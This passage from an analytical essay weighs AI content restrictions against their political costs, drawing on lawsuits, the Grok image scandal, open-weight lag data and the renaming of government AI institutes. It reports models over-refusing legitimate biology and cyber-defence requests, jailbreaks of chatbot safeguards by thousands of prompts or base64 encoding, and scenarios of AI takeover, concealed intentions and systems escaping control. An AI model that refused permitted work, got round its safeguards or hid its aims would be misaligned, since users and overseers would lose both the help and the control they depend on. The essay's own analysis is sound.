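These cases weaken the claim that restrictions prevent harm, but less than a list of break-ins suggests. Investigators find the attackers who got through, but nobody counts the people who gave up after a refusal. Needing a thousand prompts is also an obstacle, and the prompts leave a record with the company. Anthropic banned the accounts in the Mexican case, but nobody can ban a person who runs a model on their own computer. The amateur used Claude Opus, which had weaker safeguards than the classifiers on Fable 5. Anthropic says in its system card that those classifiers are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. If that is true, the failures are a reason to build better restrictions on hacking, though they also give little reason to trust a company that says it already has them.

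### Harm to users

The defender on LessWrong also said that chatbots had driven people to suicide, an allegation that families have made in court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

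Both companies then changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. Character.AI went further and stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle the Garcia case.

A lawsuit leaves open whether a chatbot caused a suicide, especially if it ends in a settlement. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that comes to over a million people a week, some of whom would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. To know whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use them. The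 case for protection here rests on the simpler point that directing a desperate teenager to help burdens other users very little.

Safeguards have greater drawbacks when they end conversations. A refusal may insult an adult who wants to talk about a dark mood, and it may be worse for someone with nobody else to talk to. Much of the work is therefore getting the model to answer well. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that the company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its own app. More capable models don't automatically handle these conversations better, and a company that dropped these measures to please engineers would risk harming people who never took part in the argument.

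### Sexual images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had fewer restrictions than its main rivals, and xAI advertised this. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok publish a version showing her in a bikini or less clothing. Some of the people pictured were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

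Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, and critics complained that it was charging for the abuse. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. The European Union later amended its AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, to prohibit AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026.

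The episode shows a weakness in any campaign against "censorship" in general. A rule against sexual output usually looks like a speech restriction, and it is one when an adult asks for an erotic story about invented people. But the woman in the photograph didn't ask for the image, and she is the one harmed by it. A member of the AI safety community who campaigned against restrictions on sexual content would need to make an immediate and prominent exception for such images.

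It also shows that a restriction can be worth having even when the capability is already public. Years before Grok, people could download image generators that did the same thing, but they needed some skill and patience and had to find somewhere to post the results. Grok removed that effort and published the picture under the victim's own post. X's restrictions brought some of the effort back, which at least made the abuse less convenient.

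### Whether open-weight models make restrictions pointless

The same objection is more serious for weapons and hacking. Many companies have published weights since Yitz argued that a block only delays the harm, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The defender's best answer is to accept Yitz's description and argue that the delay is worthwhile. A restriction on a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from becoming widely available until an open-weight model has it, so the delay lasts roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

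Estimates of that lag vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI, citing outside data, gives a range of four to eight months. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. General tests and hacking tests measure different things, so their results need not match, but both show that the lag is a matter of months and has shrunk.

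AISI takes a new open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short hacking tasks, so the gap was four months. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it comes from fewer tests.

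This method uses past data, so it can't predict how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would match them between August and November that year. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer, didn't look close. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet at hacking, but fell far behind the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. So the lag may be longest for the most dangerous skills, where defenders most need it.

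A delay of four to seven months matters because it applies to each new ability in turn. As long as the lag lasts and the closed models' safeguards hold, defenders can use models that are several months ahead of those available to attackers. A company can widen that advantage by giving defenders its strongest model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it says had already found thousands of flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. If a software maker repairs a flaw during those months and users then install the patch, a later open-weight model can't exploit it.

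Most organisations will never get access to Mythos, but they can use the delay to improve their basic security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged them to do this and to use AI in their own defence. After the ARTEX campaign, National Law Review reports, CrowdStrike advised them to patch equipment exposed to the internet and replace any passwords and keys that might have leaked. But attackers got into one Greek government body using keys from a 2022 copy of its mail directory, which it had probably never changed. A six-month delay does little for an organisation that has not replaced leaked keys in four years.

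In biology the same delay helps less, because the defences take longer to build. A company that makes DNA to order can tighten its checks on customers and sequences within a few months, but nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in that time. The delay is still useful, because a later attack is better than an immediate one and the attacker may lose interest. But defenders of restrictions can't claim that the world will be ready when the delay ends.

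The argument also depends on what open-weight developers do. If they remove dangerous abilities before publishing, the effective delay grows. Ding and Anderson report that several Chinese companies have begun to reduce the hacking abilities of their models. If engineers who resent restrictions help open-weight models catch up, the delay shrinks, and restrictions undermine the protection that justifies them. The critic's prediction about engineers, if true, would weaken the defender's case most at this point.

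However, the delay argument can't justify speech restrictions. It works for harms that people can prepare for, such as an attack on a network, but they have nothing to prepare for when someone releases an open-weight model that tells offensive jokes.

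## Opposing some restrictions and keeping others

The critic on LessWrong wanted to keep weapons blocks but drop rules against giving offence. Weapons blocks need support from people who disagree about nearly everything else, and some of them will oppose the blocks if they have learned to see every refusal as a company imposing its politics.

Other people who dislike refusals make similar exceptions. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, written by a user, makes one for help with violence. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, call safeguards "natural and necessary" when a model could help someone incite violence, commit crimes or produce images of child abuse. The position therefore has potential supporters, but it is workable only if companies can separate the two kinds of restriction and the line between them is clear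 enough to campaign on.

### Whether rudeness and danger have a common cause

Another participant in the thread doubted that the two are so easy to separate. If a company can't stop its chatbot from being rude because it can't get the chatbot to follow any rule reliably, the rudeness and the danger have the same cause.

The critic took this as a proposal for an alliance and answered with an analogy about a mass driver, a machine for launching cargo into space cheaply. The critic said that a company that wants to build one for launches doesn't share a goal with someone who wants one to destroy cities, and added that anyone who supports one side in a conflict also acquires its enemies. The other participant had used "common cause" to mean that one fault produces two effects. The critic then asked what practical difference that made.

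One participant was discussing what a rude chatbot reveals about its maker's control over it, while the critic was discussing a different question, whose side to take. The critic also conceded more than intended with the analogy, because both parties in it need the same machine. That machine corresponds to a reliable way to control a model. Someone can want that and still object to some of its uses, which is roughly Christiano's position.

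The blogger Scott Alexander had made the causal argument in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had worked hard to keep the chatbot from saying anything racist or dangerous, yet users got it to explain how to hotwire a car by writing the request in base64, a way of encoding data as text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and penalise 6,000 bad answers to halve the failure rate. Alexander also thought that correcting one fault could cause another, since penalising unhelpful answers may produce false ones, and penalising false answers may produce offensive ones.

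His conclusion answers the critic's question. He argued that people who want chatbots to be less racist and people who fear extinction should work together, because neither group will get what it wants until companies can control their models. But they would be working together on control research, which is no reason to support any particular rule about what a chatbot may say.

The argument was strongest when companies could enforce neither kind of rule. Alexander expected OpenAI to reach roughly the usual standard of computer security, where a few obsessives get through and everyone else gives up. He seems to have been about right, since the hackers needed a thousand prompts to get past Claude's refusals. Enforcement still has odd gaps. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to score the reliability of a contested claim about human populations. Claude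 Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on Anthropic's website but never through the interface that programmers use. Anthropic may have intended that difference, so OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat is a better example of unreliability. In one round, it refused the same request in 6 of 20 runs and answered it in the rest.

If both kinds of error depended on a single ability to enforce rules, developers who lacked it would tend to block harmless requests and also help with harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032, where 0 means no linear relation). On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 per cent of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to almost 30 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on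 both. This evidence is indirect, since the audit didn't compare how models handle rudeness with how they handle weapons, and a sample of only 21 models could easily miss a moderate correlation.

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute focused on extinction risk, makes Alexander's claim about more advanced systems. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that its techniques rely on people supervising the model, which they can't do reliably once the model is much smarter than they are. A polite chatbot is no evidence against this, because people can easily check whether an answer is rude. Failure to prevent even rudeness, though, would be a bad sign for the AI safety community.

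### Measured over-refusal

Early tests of over-refusal found that models refused harmless requests because of the words in them. *XSTest* (2023) put harmless questions that sound dangerous to several models, and one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It used 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas's result suggests that developers can sometimes avoid this tradeoff.

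*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older tests as close to saturated, meaning that current models pass nearly everything and the tests no longer reveal much. Separate classifiers now account for many of the remaining refusals. In the paper's test of 7,664 prompts from public collections, Claude Opus 5's input classifier blocked 794 before they reached the model, including 517 that had been labelled harmless. The model refused another 790. Most of these collections exist to test refusals, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer blocks.

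AI models now refuse controversial requests less often. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight models 64 lawful but contentious requests each, such as arguing for or against transgender athletes in women's tournaments, or writing a Facebook post claiming that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Since a smaller test in February 2024, the share of requests answered had risen from 36 to 73 per cent for Anthropic's model, from 46 to 91 for Google's and from 71 to 80 for OpenAI's. The researchers chose the topics themselves and tried each prompt only once, in English, but the gains at Anthropic and Google are too large to dismiss. The refusals reported in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* also disappeared in the next releases of both models.

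Refusals in biology have risen instead, at least at Anthropic. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that differ only in their target. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 per cent of the harmless versions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6 per cent. Both refused all of the riskiest versions, so the stricter model was no better at catching danger on this test. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing harmless prompts from risky ones, refusing 3 per cent of the harmless versions and 81.7 per cent of the riskiest.

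This doesn't prove that Grok had the better policy. Even the riskiest prompts in those sets describe plausible research, so refusing all of them isn't obviously right. Weidener and colleagues rank the models by a measure that gives equal weight to a wrongly refused scientist and a missed threat, while a company that fears a pandemic would accept refusing many scientists to stop one attacker. The test also leaves out attackers who disguise their purpose, whom a stricter filter might catch.

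Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts that any cautious model should refuse. Comparing their results with those of Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues shows how differently companies already treat speech and weapons, but only roughly, because the two groups tested different models from each company.

| Company | Lawful controversial requests answered (2025) | Harmless biology prompts refused (2026) | Plainly harmful biology prompts refused (2026) |
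|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Meta | 95% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Mistral AI | 95% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Google | 91% | 3.8% | 96% |
| OpenAI | 80% | 57.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 80% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 73% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Alibaba | 53% | 2.6% | 48% |

xAI and Google answered nearly all the controversial requests and refused nearly all the plainly harmful ones. This supports the critic, because it means that a company can relax its speech restrictions without giving up its weapons restrictions. Meta and Mistral were permissive about both. Alibaba's model refused nearly half the controversial requests, and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 per cent of the harmless biology prompts, so a Chinese model is no sure escape from refusals.

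The same figures point to a problem with the critic's remedy. By 2026, the refusals most likely to anger a scientist or programmer came from capability restrictions, and a campaign against speech restrictions would leave those in place.

### Hard cases

Cyber defence shows why capability restrictions also cause resentment. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them).

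The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent from other students. When the researchers removed these statements from the prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too.

Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, reports that four recent Claude models refused between 41 and 80 per cent of its items. Over 99 per cent of those refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The two newest models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused the least.

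Ben Pouladian, an investor and writer who owns Nvidia shares, repeats a more serious example from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. As Huang understood it, the AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack because no closed model would help. The account is second-hand, and Pouladian warns that the responders may have chosen the model for speed or because they weren't allowed to send their data elsewhere. He also concedes that an open model is no better at telling defenders from attackers, because it helps both.

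Distinguishing speech from capability can't settle this, because hacking is plainly a capability. Checking who the customer is would help more, because a verified employer is harder to fake than a claim of permission in a prompt.

Rules about self-harm fit neither kind, so a campaign that defended only capability restrictions would leave them undefended. But these rules needn't cause conflict. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law* calls for a model that raises its concerns and stays in the conversation, and a desperate user often needs a model to do the same.

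The difficulty with persuasion is scale. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues got every abstract argument they requested from Claude Sonnet 4, but only 58 per cent of the Facebook posts. A model handling a single request has no way to distinguish one person's political post, which is ordinary speech, from one of thousands written under invented names for a propaganda campaign. Refusing burdens the ordinary writer but hardly hinders the propagandist, who can write one post unaided. The company would do better to look for accounts that request posts in bulk.

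Blunt rules on social topics can also hurt people they are supposed to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues test only lawful requests, which avoids the problem of sexual images of real people that the Grok episode exposed. If the law sets the limits, companies don't have to decide what is offensive, but laws can be slow. The European prohibition takes effect almost a year after Grok's images spread. In China, following the law would also require a model to avoid the Tiananmen massacre, one of the subjects on which the Chinese models refused even to provide arguments.

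The AI safety community and engineers may disagree most about whether models should help with AI research. A model that speeds up the design of better models could bring dangerous systems sooner, so withholding that help would be a capability restriction. But AI research is everyday work for many of the engineers whose support the critic wants to keep. Many of them also reject the forecast of harm, and they have reason to doubt the motives of a company whose restriction would hold back its competitors. *GlobeBench* shows that even a restriction meant for hackers can obstruct AI researchers.

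Most of these cases are easier to judge if one asks who would be harmed and whether they consented. An engineered virus, for instance, could kill people who have never used a chatbot. But outsiders can apply this test only if companies say what harm each rule is meant to prevent. Seven of the eight companies in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' report had rules on hate speech, and none clearly stated the aim behind them. Pouladian wants companies to publish the thresholds at which their filters act and how often those filters block ordinary work. The AI safety community could demand both the aims and this filter data without deciding which speech restrictions are justified.

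### An illustrative calculation

The case for keeping weapons restrictions and dropping rules against offence can be written as a small model. It builds on the defender's argument that restrictions buy time until open-weight models catch up, and subtracts the time lost to resentment:

harm averted = (L − Σd) × Σh

L is the open-weight lag in months. For each restriction, h is the harm it prevents per month and d is how many months resentment of it cuts from the lag. Σ means the sum over all restrictions in force.

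The numbers here are invented. Suppose the lag is 4 months. A weapons restriction prevents 100 units of harm a month and shortens the lag by 0.1 months. A rule against offensive output prevents 1 unit a month but annoys more people and shortens the lag by 0.3 months.

- Weapons restriction alone: (4 − 0.1) × 100 = 390
- Both restrictions: (4 − 0.1 − 0.3) × (100 + 1) = 363.6

The offence rule averts 3.6 units of harm over the remaining lag, but it also ends the protection against weapons 0.3 months early, which adds 30 units. If resentment of the rule brings open-weight models forward by d months, the rule breaks even when (3.9 − d) × 101 = 390, which gives a d of about 0.039 months, or roughly a day. With these inputs, the rule does more harm than good if d is larger than that.

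The same calculation applies to making a weapons filter stricter. A broader filter that averted 110 units a month instead of 100 would be worth having only if the extra resentment shortened the lag by less than about 0.35 months, or 11 days. A filter that blocked more scientists without stopping any more attackers would not be worth having at any positive d.

The answer depends on d, and the size of d depends on what engineers do when a restriction annoys them. Pouladian, for example, complained but kept paying for Claude. For speech restrictions, d could even be negative. If customers prefer an inoffensive chatbot, the rule earns the company money that it can spend on staying ahead, and the lag grows.

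Adding the values of d together also probably overstates the damage, because an engineer who has already left over biology refusals can't also leave over joke refusals. But the model gives every month of protection the same value. If AI models are becoming more dangerous, the months lost at the end of the lag matter more than the earlier ones, and resentment does more damage than the calculation shows.

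The model also assumes that restrictions on closed models are fully effective, and it leaves out the harm they cause, for example when a defender can't get help during an attack. It leaves out any good that open-weight models do. And it assumes that a restriction becomes worthless once an open-weight model catches up, which is wrong for sexual images of real people, where making abuse less convenient still helps. This last assumption matters less for the offence rule in the example. Even if that rule kept averting 1 unit a month for two years, the total of 24 would be less than the 30 lost on weapons.

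Finally, the model has no term for allies, and the critic's more modest claim depends on them. If speech restrictions turned people against weapons restrictions, companies might weaken or drop the weapons restrictions, and the h for weapons would fall even if every d were zero.

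## Political costs, and the case for taking no side

Weapons restrictions depend on government support more than on anyone else's, because a company can drop a voluntary rule once it becomes expensive. In 2025 the American government joined the critics who call content restrictions censorship. The American and British governments also removed "safety" from the names of the institutes that test AI models for them that year.

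### The charge reaches governments

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke at an international summit on AI in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and promised that American AI would never become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and America's First World War soldiers as women.

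Vance mixed safety with censorship, though he never claimed they were the same thing. He warned of "massive players" that want to use AI to censor people, and said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies with an established advantage. He argued that their requests for safety rules deserved suspicion, then went straight to the George Washington example. A listener could easily conclude that one group was behind all of it. Yitz had predicted this confusion, which came from a product decision at Google that the AI safety community had not asked for.

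Much of Vance's speech, however, had nothing to do with offensive output. He also feared that excessive regulation would kill a young industry, and he complained about what European privacy law costs small firms. Someone with these views has reason to oppose AI safety laws even if chatbots have no content restrictions. The charge of censorship was clearly useful to Vance, but it probably isn't why he came to oppose such laws.

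He also made an exception much like the critic's, saying that stopping a predator from reaching a child online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people", so even a hostile politician left room for capability restrictions, at least against foreigners.

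President Trump turned the complaint into policy that July with an executive order on "woke AI". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models. The order itself, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is much narrower. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with exceptions for national security systems. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt or other documents that reveal any built-in ideological judgements. Yitz and the Future of Free Speech researchers had wanted similar openness from companies.

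The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order, and neither of its principles plainly forbids a model from refusing to help with nerve gas. Trump's most direct attack on speech restrictions therefore left capability restrictions alone. The order even uses the AI safety community's vocabulary, calling diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI".

Trump's order weakens the case for a campaign by the AI safety community. From July 2025, it gave companies that wanted federal contracts a financial reason to relax their speech restrictions. They may not have needed that reason, since Google's and Anthropic's models were already answering far more controversial requests by September, though guidance on applying the order wasn't due until late November. An AI safety organisation that joined in would have added little pressure, and many people on the left would have assumed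 it supported the order.

### What the British institute lost and kept

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus "on bias or freedom of speech". The critic wants this same separation, which the government applied to its own research.

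It is hard to tell how much the institute gave up. Kyle said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. But The Independent noted that Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, had wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Both accounts could be true, because an institute with a broad remit can still spend most of its time on weapons. The institute certainly lost a stated purpose, but the official texts don't name any project it stopped.

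In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, would deal with bias instead. He added, without citing evidence, that the change matched what the public expects of such an institute. That claim is the closest any of these officials came to the critic's argument that mixing the two subjects loses support.

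The institute kept its work on weapons and hacking. It also kept the subject that matters most to the AI safety community, the risks that Kyle told Parliament might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would look for ways to prevent abusers from making sexual images of children. The government readily treated a rule against such images as a matter of crime, not speech.

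The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as one of the worried experts. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact found the change "disappointing". Dropping a subject alienates the people who work on it, but the critic considers only the allies that the AI safety community would gain.

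### What the American institute lost and kept

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the country's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He named national security, not safety, as the pretext, yet went on to promise that AI systems would stay secure by the government's "national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick gave no example of anything the institute had censored.

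The centre's tasks changed less than its name. It would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop judged at the time that its main role was "more or less the same". Lutnick also told the centre to examine rival countries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

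Unlike Kyle's list, his leaves out the danger of a model that causes harm without anyone directing it to. This may mean little, since the list gives only examples, but a sceptic could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude any danger that hasn't happened yet. In that case, even a clean separation between speech and weapons would leave out the AI safety community's main concern.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has struggled since. An Associated Press report, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that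 the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Some critics fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

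Even so, work related to weapons goes on. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI published in October 2026 to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

Meanwhile, the British institute is growing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. Both governments had distanced their institutes from questions of speech in the first half of 2025, so that step can't explain why one prospered and the other struggled. Neither case shows how an institute that kept working on bias would have fared.

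The two institutes are the closest thing to a test of the critic's remedy, and what happened at them supports part of it. Officials quickly separated catastrophic risk from speech, and the work on weapons survived. But the institutes test models and don't decide what a chatbot may say. Ending research on bias there doesn't make ChatGPT refuse fewer requests, so an engineer tired of refusals would have had no reason to notice the change.

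### Alexander's case for neutrality

The AI safety community could also try to stay out of such fights. Scott Alexander recommended this for open-weight models in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, a month after more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting them. He notes that some of the letter's supporters suspect the AI safety community of leading the opposition. He calls the suspicion reasonable, because nobody can make an open-weight model permanently safe, but thinks it is wrong. Most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and he knows of none that has made opposition to open weights central to its work. A few have proposed policies that would end open-weight models, but they treat this as collateral damage.

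Alexander is neutral too, although he doubts that open weights can last. He argues that people resent even a small sacrifice to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first sign of one, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the recent Hugging Face incident. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of political capital, so he thinks a movement should do it only when waiting for a first, limited disaster (he calls it a "foreshock") would be too late.

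World takeover by a superintelligent AI passes this test. The AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, as Japan hid its plans before Pearl Harbor, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Criminal hacking doesn't pass, because although criminals may do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, Alexander expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses. He thinks the same of bioterrorism, but with less confidence. Open weights have many supporters who are sure they are right, so he expects the AI safety community to lose any fight with them now and have no goodwill left for the dangers that come without warning. He thinks the community should publish its honest prediction and take no action.

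His one exception is that the community may support policies that are good for other reasons and happen to hurt open-weight models, provided it admits the damage.

Part of this depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Alexander isn't very worried about a takeover by an open-weight model because he puts the lag at about six months, which would give the makers of closed models time to warn everyone and prepare. He also writes that the lag has held steady for years, but AISI and Epoch AI have both measured a decline in it.

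Alexander doesn't discuss whether the community should oppose speech restrictions, but by his test it clearly shouldn't use any political capital on them, because no catastrophe will follow from a chatbot's refusal to write an offensive joke. The critic could reply that this campaign would earn goodwill. It might do so among engineers who hate refusals, but it would lose goodwill among people who want rules against hate speech, and probably at the companies whose cooperation the community needs on weapons. Nobody has measured how much goodwill the campaign would gain or lose.

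Silence can also hurt an organisation, because people may misread it. By Alexander's own account, most organisations said nothing about open weights, and their supporters drew the wrong conclusion. An organisation that wants credit for being neutral about speech restrictions would have to announce its neutrality, roughly as Christiano did in 2022, though this would be much less of a burden than campaigning.

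### Whether a small attack would come first

The weakest step in Alexander's argument is his claim that a small biological attack would precede a large one. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. Someone who would have killed one person with anthrax letters will kill two, and the government will panic and ban everything. He finds it reassuring that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of incidents killed no one.

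A small attack has provoked a strong reaction before. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the United States tightened its rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. But the median death toll is a poor guide to the danger, which lies in the rare attack that kills far more people. A median of zero also weakens his case, because at least half of these attacks killed nobody, and the incompetence that keeps attacks harmless also makes a warning less likely.

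Alexander raises the main difficulty himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack at all between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A short calculation shows how much depends on the speed. If attacks occur independently of one another, the chance of getting no warning is

P(no warning) = e^(−λpT)

where λ is the number of AI-assisted attacks per year, p is the share of them that kill someone and are traced to AI, and T is the time in years between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The inputs below are invented, with p set at a half, which is generous given the median.

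| AI-assisted attacks per year | No warning if the increase takes a year | No warning if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 78% |
| 4 | 14% | 61% |

The second row reflects Alexander's reply that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. This makes a warning considerably more likely if the increase takes a year, but if it takes three months, the world would probably get no warning even with twice as many attacks.

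The calculation also assumes that attacks get worse gradually, and they may not. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin don't spread from person to person, and Alexander himself notes that they don't scale. An attack that kills millions would need something contagious, and building a virus takes many steps that all have to work. If there are ten steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.1 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the total rises to about 11 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher. A modest improvement at every step can therefore turn near-certain failure into a real danger without any smaller attacks happening first. Any warning would be a failed attempt that the police happened to discover.

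Alexander's argument works best for amateurs, because his reason for expecting no warning of an AI takeover also applies to competent people. A competent group that wanted to cause a pandemic would avoid a small attack that would expose it, and Anthropic is most worried about trained teams of this kind.

Alexander also replies that hacking alone will frighten governments into acting. The autumn of 2026 was an early and incomplete test of this. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later the British government announced its new money for AISI, along with £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. It must have planned most of this spending before the shutdowns, but The Straits Times also links the spending to earlier incidents involving OpenAI's and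 Anthropic's models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that the budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. Alarm about computer security therefore seems to have helped pay for defences against biological threats, as Alexander would hope.

The American reaction was weaker. After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and ABC News notes that his administration hasn't said how it will check on them. Alexander predicts panic and bans, which would go much further than money and promises. He could fairly answer that nobody had died. But a ban would come too late for any model that people had already downloaded, and an American ban wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who, as he says, make the best open-weight models.

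If the premise about small attacks is wrong, biology belongs with AI takeover among the dangers that justify early action. The AI safety community could then defend the biology filters on closed models and press open-weight developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge before release. It could do both without opposing open weights in general or seeking to ban them.

### Who polarised whom

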